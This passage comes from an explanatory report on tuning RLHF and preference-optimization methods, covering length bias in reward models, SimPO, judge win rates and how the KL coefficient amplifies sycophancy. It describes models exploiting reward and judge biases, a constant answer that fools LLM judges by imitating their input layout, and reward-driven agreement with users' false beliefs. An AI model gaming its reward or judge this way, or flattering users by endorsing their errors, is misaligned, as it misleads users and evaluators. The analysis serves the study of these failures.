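| Loose | 0.01 | 280 | 60 | 54 |
| Loose | 0.005 | 340 | 67 | 55 |
| Tight | 0.02 | 225 | 56 | 55.5 |
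| Tight | 0.01 | 250 | 60 | 57 |
| Tight | 0.005 | 280 | 64 | 58 |

Loose clipping gets the highest raw score, 67, because it lets the answers grow longer. At 280 tokens, it scores only 60, below tight clipping's 64.

The team can't choose a model to release from the front alone, because the 340-token run is also on it, with the highest score of any run. To choose between that run and the best one with tight clipping, the team needs to know how much of the judge's preference for longer answers is bias. If none of it is, the 340-token run is the best. The two runs differ by 3 points and 60 tokens, so the tightly clipped run is better if the judge gives more than half a point of undeserved credit for every ten extra tokens. The last column uses an assumed bias of one point for every ten tokens.

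### What the settings did

Chen and colleagues varied five PPO settings: β from 0.0025 to 0.02, the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and three values each of PPO clipping, experience batch size and reward clipping. The full grid has 324 combinations and would take about 28,500 GPU-hours, at 11 hours on eight GPUs per combination. The team did not finish the runs with the smallest β.

A larger β kept answers from growing too long, but it also kept the model close to Vicuna and lowered the win score. The experiments of Singhal and colleagues showed the same trade-off. With reward clipping, β made little difference at lengths near Vicuna's average of 220 tokens.

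PPO clipping stops training from raising an answer's probability once that probability has grown by a factor of 1 + ε since the model wrote the answer. Smaller values of ε raised the front by around 2.5 points. When the team also clipped rewards, however, ε values of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2, which is hard to explain except as an interaction with other settings or noise.

The experience batch size is the number of answers the model writes before a round of updates, each of which uses 32 answers. With an experience batch of 32, the current model wrote every answer, while with 256, an older version wrote seven-eighths of them. Larger batches made long answers more likely and lowered the win score at Vicuna's length. The team had expected older answers to help, because a less trained model has had less chance to learn to exploit the reward.

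At an experience batch of 32, PPO clipping never takes effect, so runs at that size that differ only in ε are effectively repeats of the same configuration. The spread of their scores would measure how much scores vary by chance alone.

Reward clipping limits scores to the range from −c to c, so a model gains nothing by pushing an answer's reward above c. With PPO, the right limit raised the win score at answer lengths near Vicuna's. With ReMax, a simpler algorithm, a limit of 1 was strict enough to hinder learning.

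Tuning all these settings together gave the best PPO results with an ordinary reward model. Chen and colleagues found no simple rule for how to do this, and they don't report a separate effect for the learning rate.

A front keeps the best run at each length, so a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky result. In the team's main comparison, this worked against its own proposal, because the ordinary reward model had more runs.

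### Taking length out of the reward

A direct remedy is to subtract a penalty of α for every token. By the earlier formula, average length then changes with t at the rate

dE[L]/dt = Cov(L, r) − α · Var(L)

The pressure on length disappears when α equals Cov(L, r)/Var(L), the slope of a line fitted to reward against length. But this slope changes during training because the answers change. Chen and colleagues note that the covariance changes, and they settled for a constant α tuned by trial and error. The penalty raised the front, but by less than their main proposal, a reward model with two outputs.

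Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, had already tried a similar division of labour. They trained a small model on noisy inputs to pick up length while the main reward model learned the rest, then discarded the small model before PPO. ODIN, the method of Chen and colleagues, does this within one model by adding a second output layer. One output, r_Q, should reflect quality and the other, r_L, length. Training fits their sum to human preferences with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and adds the term

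|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This term is smallest when the length output follows length perfectly and the quality output is uncorrelated with it. A further term pushes the two layers' weights to be orthogonal, so that they read different features. PPO then uses only r_Q.

Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between reward and length was 0.42 for the ordinary model and 0.01 for the two-output model, while accuracy on held-out preferences dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The ordinary model was only about four points more accurate than a rule that always chose the longer answer, which people preferred in 66% of the test pairs. When people preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary model agreed just 39% of the time, and the two-output model 45%.

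These accuracies imply that the ordinary model chose the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and the two-output model in about 73%, both more often than people did. The likely reason a reward with almost no correlation with length still favors longer answers is that the correlation pools answers to many prompts, whereas each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. Training responds to differences between answers to the same prompt, so a pooled correlation near zero doesn't guarantee that training has stopped favoring longer answers.

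At lengths of 210 tokens or more, the two-output reward still gave a higher front than the ordinary one with both PPO and ReMax, even though the ordinary reward had the benefit of length penalties and reward clipping. Eight college students then compared answers from the best models of each kind, with 60 prompts at each of three lengths and at least three ratings per pair. They preferred the two-output model's answers at every length, by a margin that grew with length.

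The students had instructions to value brevity, which may have helped the method with less length bias. More importantly for tuning, the models in each comparison gave answers of similar average length, so the students never chose between the run with the highest raw score and a shorter one. The study therefore supports the new reward model but doesn't show how long people want answers to be.

### When people want the longer answer

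The case against correcting for length is that people often want more detail. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) concede that this applies to their own method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They note that people tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for long answers. The right correlation between reward and length may therefore be somewhat above zero, though they did not measure this.

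A reasonable check is whether a reward model scores the longer answer higher about as often as people prefer it. In the Anthropic test data that Zhao and colleagues used, people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. The first three columns below give the accuracy of reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B, and the last is calculated from those accuracies and the 58%.

| Reward model | All pairs | People preferred the longer | People preferred the shorter | Chooses the longer answer |
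|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

In bias fitting, the group's own method, a small network learns how reward varies with length, and the reward model is then trained to be uncorrelated with the fitted curve. The curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a constant penalty per token would be too weak for short answers or too strong for long ones.

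The bias-fitting reward model was designed to remove the effect of length, yet it came closest to people's rate of choosing the longer answer. When the group used each reward model to label comparisons for DPO, the trained model's answers averaged 174 tokens with bias fitting and 254 with the ordinary reward model. With GPT-4 as judge, the shorter answers still beat the supervised model's more often, winning 67% of the time compared with 62% for the longer ones, before any adjustment for length. No people judged these answers.

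Singhal and colleagues had a similar result on Stack. They balanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, and PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the reference model's. The judges preferred these answers to those from the standard run 57% of the time. But balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy on all three datasets, and on RLCD the PPO model trained with the balanced reward model lost to the standard run. Length seems to be mostly a shortcut in some datasets and a useful signal in others, which is a reason not to apply the same correction everywhere.

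### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent reward models favour length much less than those of 2023, and some are now biased against it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench2 leaderboard. Each model chose between a wrong answer to a school mathematics question and a correct one that was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). An unbiased model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model based on DeBERTa chose it more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often, so padding could make them prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

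On the varied prompts of RewardBench2, the leaderboard's top model still gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Among answers to the same prompt, the five models' correlations averaged 0.10 in absolute value. Singhal and colleagues found much higher correlations, from 0.55 to 0.72, but with different models and prompts.

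Length corrections can also affect pooled and same-prompt correlations differently. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested a published method that subtracts a fitted length curve from finished reward scores. On AlpacaEval prompts, the method reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it left the four newer reward models favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction, regardless of direction. On mathematics questions, it left all five models favouring longer answers.

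Some tests of bias cannot detect overcorrection towards shorter answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. These pairs expose a model that favours length, but a model that always chose the shorter answer would get every pair right.

Formatting, like length, can raise a reward score without improving the answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as features that reward models may favour, and measures each by counting it. A developer could plot these counts for every run in a sweep with almost no extra computation.

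Judges still have such preferences too. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that the scores language models gave rose with answer length, both overall and on each quality they graded. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style-bias scores of 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction and warns that this bias could disadvantage models trained on text with less Markdown, the notation for headings, lists and bold type. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) found that a QwQ-32B-based judge's sensitivity to formatting inflated the scores of high-performing models in particular. Sweeps are unusually vulnerable to that error because they select the highest-scoring model.

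A heavier length penalty can make a model less accurate and more confident. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a recent reward model, using either no length penalty or one of two strengths, and repeated each run with four random seeds. Between no penalty and the strongest one, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, both stayed at the original model's level. Reward models already tend to score expressions of doubt lower, and a length penalty discourages them further because they add words.

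Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the damage. A plot of win score against length would not have shown it either, unless the judge detected that more of the short, confident answers were wrong.

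## SimPO and tuning by judge win rate

Researchers who propose a variant of DPO usually compare it with others on public benchmarks judged by a language model, and they often tune with those benchmarks in mind. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) describe one such variant, Simple Preference Optimization, in *SimPO*. They list the settings they tried and the ones they kept, and report some of the damage that the kept settings did.

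### Two benchmarks and a correction for length

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo judges the tested model's answer against one it wrote itself. A score of 50% means that the judge picks the model's answers as often as its own. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, mostly technical problems. GPT-4 Turbo is again the judge, but it compares the model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. Meng and colleagues also used MT-Bench, which grades single answers from 1 to 10, but with only 80 prompts it hardly separated the methods.

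AlpacaEval 2 reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one. Dubois and colleagues, who introduced the second in 2024, fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ(a + b · tanh(ΔL/s) + c_x)

Here a is the model's general advantage over its opponent, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and c_x adjusts for the difficulty of prompt x. The tanh function levels off, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect. The length-controlled win rate is the formula's average prediction over all prompts with ΔL set to 0.

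If a is −0.2, b is 0.8 and the difficulty term is zero, the formula gives the model a 60% chance of winning when its answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, and a 45% chance when the answers are the same length.

The correction can change which method looks better. In one comparison by Meng and colleagues, a method called CPO wrote answers about 50% longer than SimPO's. CPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.8%, but its length-controlled rate was 23.8%. On Arena-Hard, which had no such correction, CPO scored slightly higher than SimPO, 22.6% to 21.0%. Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours longer answers, though a gap that small could also be chance.

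Length control removes the average effect of length on the judge's verdicts, including any part that reflects useful detail. It does not adjust for the judge's other preferences, such as for formatting or tone.

### What β means in SimPO

SimPO trains on fixed pairs of answers, as DPO does, but it has no reference model. Its loss for a pair is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

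where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by length turns the log-probability of the whole answer into an average per token. Without the division, longer answers would have lower scores simply because they contain more tokens. The margin γ is the amount by which the preferred answer's score must exceed the other's before the loss treats the pair as better than a toss-up.

The ratio γ/β is easier to interpret than either number alone. If β is 2 and γ is 1, the toss-up point is a gap of 0.5 in average log-probability. At that gap, the preferred answer's typical token is about 1.65 times as probable as the other answer's.

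SimPO's β is not a KL coefficient, and a result from *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) helps show the difference. The paper's loss combines a separate penalty with a preference term that is, up to a constant factor, SimPO's loss without the length division and the margin. If the data are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the trained model can represent any distribution, minimizing the preference term gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β). The ideal solution in RLHF multiplies this exponential by the reference model's probability. When β is very large, RLHF therefore returns the reference model, while minimizing the preference term would spread probability evenly over every possible answer, including nonsensical ones.

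Real SimPO runs end far from that limit because they start from a good model and take small steps. In practice, a larger β even kept SimPO closer to its starting point, as it does with DPO. This is probably because the loss flattens sooner when β is large, so a pair stops changing the weights after a smaller change in the model. Meng and colleagues attribute the low KL distances they measured to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models. They concede that, without an explicit penalty, a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

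*Soft Preference Optimization* includes a penalty on how far the model shifts, computed on answers that the model writes during training. The argument is that constraining the model only on the answers in the dataset can let it shift a great deal on other answers. SimPO has neither kind of constraint, so its learning rate matters more than usual.

### Forty-eight combinations and an unnamed score

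Meng and colleagues trained models from the Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B families. Their "Base" models had only supervised fine-tuning on open data, and their "Instruct" models were the developers' released chatbots. After preliminary trials, they fixed the batch size at 128 and trained for one pass through the data. For SimPO, they searched two values of β (2.0 and 2.5), six values of γ from 0.3 to 1.6, and four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The settings they kept are below, with the decoding temperature they used on AlpacaEval 2.

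| Starting model | β | γ | γ/β | Learning rate | Decoding temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.7 |
| Mistral Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 |

Each of the four learning rates was selected once. The γ values selected for the two Mistral models were the highest and lowest on the grid, both outside the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that the paper recommends for general use. When the team later relabelled the training pairs for Llama 3 Instruct with a stronger reward model, it used a β of 10 and a γ of 3, far outside the original search range. Like the KL coefficients in earlier sections, these values don't seem to carry over from one project to the next.

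The margin γ mattered much more for Mistral Base than for Mistral Instruct. Setting it to 0 lowered the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% for Base, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% for Instruct.

The paper does not state which score the team used to choose the winning settings. Its appendix on tuning says that the learning rate "greatly influences the benchmark performance" and mentions no separate validation set. Another appendix, on a later model, says that the team "relied solely on automated metrics" during development. The most natural reading is that the team also used some or all of the reported benchmarks to choose the settings.

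If they did, the reported win rates are somewhat too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Comparisons between methods are less affected, since Meng and colleagues tuned the rival methods too. The search ranges allow 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO. Even if all the runs were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by less than one point on AlpacaEval 2, where the standard error is at most 1.4 points. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. Two other rivals, SLiC and a length-penalized DPO, had at least as many combinations as SimPO and still scored lower.

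Luck is therefore a poor explanation of SimPO's lead. A more serious concern is that a search on these benchmarks finds the settings with the highest win rate under GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison then shows which method can be tuned to the highest win rate with that judge, which may not be the method that people would choose.

### Decoding temperature as a tuned setting

The temperatures in the table differ because the team chose them in different ways. For Mistral Base, it copied 0.7 from the AlpacaEval configuration of Zephyr, an earlier open model. For Mistral Instruct, it used 0.5, following another published model. For Llama 3, it searched over 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the Base model trained with DPO, then used 0.9 for every method and for both Llama models.

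The paper doesn't say which score was used to choose the temperature either. It was most likely AlpacaEval 2, where the temperature applied, since the same models always took the most likely token on Arena-Hard. The chosen temperature was again at the edge of the grid.

The team ran the temperature search with DPO, so the search can't have favoured SimPO on Llama 3 Base and may have slightly disadvantaged it. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so probabilities proportional to exp(r/β) become proportional to exp(r/(β · T)). A model with a flatter distribution can therefore match a sharper one if it is sampled at a lower temperature, though only approximately, because language models apply the temperature one token at a time. So a temperature that suits DPO's distribution may be too high or too low for SimPO's.

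Every method within a row of the table used the same temperature, so comparisons within a row are fair in that respect. Comparing results across rows, or with other entries on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, mixes the effects of training and decoding choices. A developer who plans to run a model at one temperature learns little from its win rate at another.

### The learning rate the judge preferred

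After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users reported that the models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. To find out why, the team retrained Llama 3 Instruct at several learning rates. In the table, GSM8K tests school mathematics, MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
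|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At half the released learning rate, the model kept nearly all its mathematical ability and still gained 18.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. Doubling the rate to the released value added another 9.1 points but lowered its GSM8K score by 19.6. The AlpacaEval 2 score doesn't reveal this loss because it keeps rising, and controlling for length doesn't help because the loss has nothing to do with length.

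A second experiment shows the same conflict. The team added an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answers, which should keep the model closer to sensible text. Accuracy on another version of the mathematics test rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. A developer choosing by the judge would drop the supervised loss, even though it might well be worth keeping for mathematics.

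A judge's win rate and performance on mathematics had already diverged in the Allen Institute's sweep of β. In this case, the setting with the highest win rate went into a released model, and users noticed the damage.

The conflict doesn't always arise. On Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter chatbot from Google, learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁷, 8 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ gave length-controlled win rates of 71.7%, 72.4% and 71.0%, and the GSM8K score stayed within a point of its starting value of 87.4%. The team does not know why the two model families behave differently. It released the model trained at 8 × 10⁻⁷, which scored highest on both judged benchmarks, though the margins could easily be noise. On Arena-Hard that model scored 59.1%, compared with 58.3% for the other two and 58.9% for a DPO model trained on the same data. SimPO therefore beat DPO on this benchmark only at the learning rate the team picked.

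### Votes on Chatbot Arena

The Gemma model also provides the best evidence for tuning by judge win rate. Meng and colleagues submitted the SimPO version to Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The original Gemma model ranked 36th. The SimPO version ranked 25th as of 16 September 2024, ahead of every other model with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

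The tuning relied on automated scores, with no human ratings of the trained models, but it produced a model that people preferred to the one it started from. The voters had no part in the tuning and wrote their own prompts, so the ranking should not have improved if SimPO had only taught Gemma to exploit GPT-4 Turbo's quirks.

The result is weaker evidence of how large the improvement was. On AlpacaEval 2, the tuned model had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, against 55.0% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Taken at face value, those rates would make a 9-billion-parameter model much better than GPT-4 Turbo. Real users ranked it 25th, which suggests a more modest gain.

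It also doesn't test the choice of settings. The team submitted only its best-scoring model, so nobody knows whether voters would have liked the DPO version, or a SimPO run at another learning rate, just as much. For Gemma the choice probably made little difference, since the runs were so similar. A more interesting test would have compared Llama 3 trained at 5 × 10⁻⁷ with the released version, trained at 10⁻⁶. The judge clearly preferred the released version, and people might have agreed on everyday questions but noticed its mistakes in arithmetic.

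### Choosing by accuracy, reporting the peak

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, compare their proposed method, MMPO, with DPO and SimPO on models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They chose their settings without a judge, using reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model's own implicit score is higher for the preferred answer. Reward accuracy takes little compute to measure because the model doesn't have to write anything.

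Selecting β by reward accuracy gave the smallest value on the grid, 0.01, for every model. This resembles the result for training reward at the start of the report, although the proof there does not cover reward accuracy. Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct however small the difference in scores, and does not penalize moving away from the reference model. A small β lets training push the two answers in each pair further apart before the loss flattens, which may improve the ranking but make the answers worse.

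With DPO, a β of 0.01 gave the highest win rate at 360 million and 8 billion parameters. At 1 billion, the same β lowered the win rate from 44.7% to 11.8% over five passes through the data, while a β of 0.05 reached 51.4%. Meng and colleagues found that raising SimPO's margin, γ, kept improving reward accuracy, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Rafailov and colleagues had also found no relation between this kind of accuracy and the win rate.

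After seeing which β gave the best accuracy, Najafi and Fyshe trained every model for five passes at β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5 and reported the peaks. Their win rates are length-controlled averages from two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Each model competes against its own supervised version, so a score below 50% means the judges preferred the model before preference fine-tuning. General accuracy is an average over ten question-answering tests.

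| Model and method | Best win rate | General accuracy at that point | Best general accuracy | Win rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135M, MMPO | 68.1 | 34.1 | 34.4 | 61.9 |
| 135M, DPO | 16.3 | 32.8 | 33.1 | 6.2 |
| 360M, MMPO | 67.5 | 36.5 | 36.6 | 66.5 |
| 360M, DPO | 71.8 | 35.0 | 36.6 | 57.1 |
| 1B, MMPO | 67.3 | 43.9 | 46.7 | 64.0 |
| 1B, DPO | 51.5 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 46.6 |
| 8B, MMPO | 63.4 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 |
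| 8B, DPO | 64.5 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 64.0 |

Picking a checkpoint by general accuracy instead of win rate can lead to a very different model. For DPO at 360 million parameters, the checkpoint with the best general accuracy is 1.6 points more accurate than the one with the best win rate, but its win rate is nearly 15 points lower. At 8 billion, a developer could gain 1.8 points of accuracy by giving up half a point of win rate, which looks worthwhile.

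Peak scores also leave out what happens later in training. At 360 million parameters, DPO peaks at 71.8% and MMPO at 67.5%. But DPO reached its peak after one pass and had fallen to 53.2% by the fifth, while MMPO stood at 65% to 67%. Whether DPO's higher peak matters more than MMPO's better final model depends on whether the developer can find the peak in practice, which requires a judge or people to evaluate every checkpoint. A table of peaks can be made only after somebody has done this, and here the same judges were used to find the peaks and to produce the reported scores.

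### SimPO's collapse in other hands

SimPO is not in that table, but Najafi and Fyshe describe its results. On the smallest model, with 135 million parameters, its win rate fell from an early peak of about 37% to between 5% and 20%. Even at the peak, the judges preferred the model that SimPO had started from. Najafi and Fyshe say that they could not reproduce SimPO's advantage over DPO and that DPO did better in all their experiments. Their figures for the smallest model contradict the second claim, since DPO's win rate never rose above 16.3%.

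The experiment isn't a close test of SimPO as Meng and colleagues proposed it. The largest β was 0.5, a quarter of the smallest value in the original search. Training ran for five passes instead of one, with learning rates of at least 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the original maximum. The Llama runs also trained small added matrices instead of all the weights. That normally calls for a higher learning rate, so the difference in rates is less concerning for those runs. The formula Najafi and Fyshe print for SimPO also has no division by length. If their software left it out too, they tested a version that Meng and colleagues had found much worse, with a win rate of 11.9% against 21.5% on Mistral Base.

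If the software did divide by length, the small β could explain the collapse. The strength with which a pair pushes on the weights is proportional to

σ(γ − β · g)

where g is the gap in average log-probability between the preferred answer and the other. Take a pair that training has already separated very widely, with a gap of 5. With a β of 2 and a γ of 3.2, the factor is about 0.001, so the pair has almost stopped pushing. With a β of 0.01 and a γ of 0.016, which has the same ratio, it is still 0.49, nearly the same as at the start. The gradient is also multiplied by β, but the Adam optimizer largely cancels a constant factor of that kind. Training would go on driving the pairs apart for five passes with nothing to hold it back.

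This explanation is a conjecture, since neither paper includes the experiment that would settle it. But it shows how a sweep can make a method look bad by testing the wrong range of values. Values that suit DPO's β, which multiplies a sum over hundreds of tokens, may be far too small for SimPO's β, which multiplies an average.

### Selecting on AlpacaEval 1, reporting on AlpacaEval 2

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, state that they chose their settings on AlpacaEval 1, the benchmark's earlier version, and reported results on AlpacaEval 2. Both versions use the same 805 prompts, but the opponent in AlpacaEval 1 is the much weaker GPT-3.5.

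Their method is meant to stop DPO from moving probability onto answers outside the dataset, the problem Rafailov and colleagues had illustrated. They add a penalty that grows as the combined probability of the two answers, adjusted for length, departs from its value under the reference model. A new coefficient, λ, sets its strength. They call the result N-DPO, or N-SimPO when the same penalty is added to SimPO.

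These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The last column gives the change, in points, in average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 1 (selection) | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90.0 | 25.1 | 18.8 | – |
| DPO | 91.7 | 24.2 | 21.7 | −3.3 |
| N-DPO | 91.3 | 27.6 | 25.0 | +3.0 |
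| SimPO | 88.9 | 28.7 | 26.7 | +1.1 |
| N-SimPO | 85.5 | 27.1 | 25.5 | +3.7 |

Both SimPO models rank below the untuned model on the selection score but at the top on the length-controlled score. Of the four tuned models, DPO has the best selection score and the worst length-controlled win rate. A good model beats an opponent as weak as GPT-3.5 about nine times in ten, which leaves little room for tuning to raise the win rate. If AlpacaEval 1 orders finished models so differently from the length-controlled score, it probably also missed the best settings within each method.

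This drawback comes from keeping the two scores apart, and it is arguably worth accepting, because a reported score that wasn't used to choose the settings is less inflated by luck. The separation is only partial here, since both scores use the same 805 prompts. A model that happened to suit those prompts would benefit both in tuning and in the reported score.

The sweep tested nine combinations for DPO, from three learning rates and three values of β. For N-DPO it also varied λ over five values, giving 45 combinations, so the new method had more chances to find a good setting. The β chosen for DPO was the smallest tested for all three starting models. Tuning by a judge's win rate thus favoured weak constraints here, as tuning by reward accuracy did for Najafi and Fyshe.

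Im and colleagues describe N-DPO as robust to the choice of λ because reward accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points as λ went from 0.025 to 0.1, with the other settings retuned at each value. They don't report how the win rate changed over that range. Since accuracy has been a poor guide to win rates, the win rate could be more sensitive to λ than accuracy was.

The win rates are less certain than the table suggests. The paper reports N-DPO's length-controlled win rate on Llama as 25.0% in its main results and 29.4% in its ablation, with the same AlpacaEval 1 score in both. It doesn't explain this 4.4-point difference, which is larger than N-DPO's 3.3-point lead over DPO. The text describes that lead as a relative improvement of over 20%, but the main results give 15%. In the ablation, length-normalized DPO without the new penalty scored 28.5%, so most of the gain on Llama seems to come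 from dividing by length.

The general test results support the penalty better on Llama, where DPO lost 3.3 points and N-DPO gained 3.0. Results were mixed on OLMo, a weaker open model. Adding the penalty to SimPO raised the raw win rate from 3.7% to 10.0%, but the average on general tests fell 4.8 points below the untuned model's, compared with 0.7 points for plain SimPO. On a set of easy science questions, the model with the penalty scored 14 points below the untuned one. The selection score had favoured a higher learning rate for SimPO with the penalty than for plain SimPO, much as the judged benchmarks did for Llama 3.

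### A constant answer that wins

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng and colleagues submitted the same text as the answer to every question and won a large majority of comparisons on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Length control did not prevent this. The text imitates the layout in which the judge receives the two answers, so that the judge misreads what it is supposed to compare.

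This means that a high judge win rate doesn't guarantee even minimal quality. A sweep that selects on win rate alone would choose the constant answer over every model that actually answers the prompts.

The sweeps described here seem unlikely to produce a forged judging form like the one Zheng and colleagues designed to fool the judge. DPO and SimPO train on a fixed set of normal answers and do not use the judge's verdicts, and a sweep over β, γ and the learning rate only chooses among a few dozen models trained that way. The failures in these sweeps were more ordinary, such as lost arithmetic ability.

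It is weaker when the judge supplies the training reward. Reinforcement learning then samples many thousands of answers and reinforces those the judge scores highly, so a trick needs to turn up only a few times to spread. The models trained against a rubric judge ended up writing repeated headers and placeholder lists, which was already some way toward such a trick, though no one had designed it for them.

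A model that gives every prompt the same answer is easy to catch, because anyone who reads two of its answers will notice. Flattery is harder to spot, since each answer fits its prompt and may please the person reading it.

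## How the KL coefficient affects sycophancy

Flattery and agreement can also spread through training without anyone choosing them, and how far they spread depends on the KL coefficient. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the effect for ideal training. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

They count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the prompt signals. The user may state the belief outright or imply it, for instance by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. Mistakes without such a cue don't count, and neither does praise with no factual error.

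### The change as a covariance

Let g(x, y) be any measurable feature of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the user's error and 0 if it corrects it. At any point along the range of β, the rate at which the average of g changes with 1/β is its covariance with the reward, just as for length and human value. The paper's first theorem gives the whole change, from the reference model to the ideal trained model π_β:

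E_β[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

The covariance is over the reference model's answers, and Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers. The proof starts from the closed-form solution, which weights each reference answer by exp(r/β)/Z(x), so E_β[g] equals E_ref[g · exp(r/β)]/Z(x). Subtracting E_ref[g] gives (E_ref[g · exp(r/β)] − E_ref[g] · Z(x))/Z(x). Because Z(x) is E_ref[exp(r/β)], the numerator is the covariance of g and exp(r/β).

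Everything on the right-hand side comes from the starting model, so a developer could in principle predict the effect of any β before training by sampling the model's answers, scoring them, and marking which ones agree with the user. At small β, though, the prediction would depend on a few very high-scoring answers, which a modest sample could miss.

When every answer either agrees or corrects, the theorem becomes simpler. Let p be the share of starting answers that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. Then

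change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z(x)

Put another way, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

When β is large, optimization is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change in sycophancy is then approximately p(1 − p)/β times the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers, so sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average.

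### A half-point lead

Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the user's error, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 points above every correction. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.5, or 1.65. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.41, so 29% of answers now agree with the error. The last column gives the shares when corrections score 0.5 points higher instead.

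| β | Agreement scores 0.5 higher | Correction scores 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ (reference model) | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 24% | 16% |
| 1 | 29% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.2% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.5 means that labellers prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons, a ratio of 1.65 to 1. Ideal training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by that ratio raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 148, so a mild preference among labellers makes the model agree almost every time.

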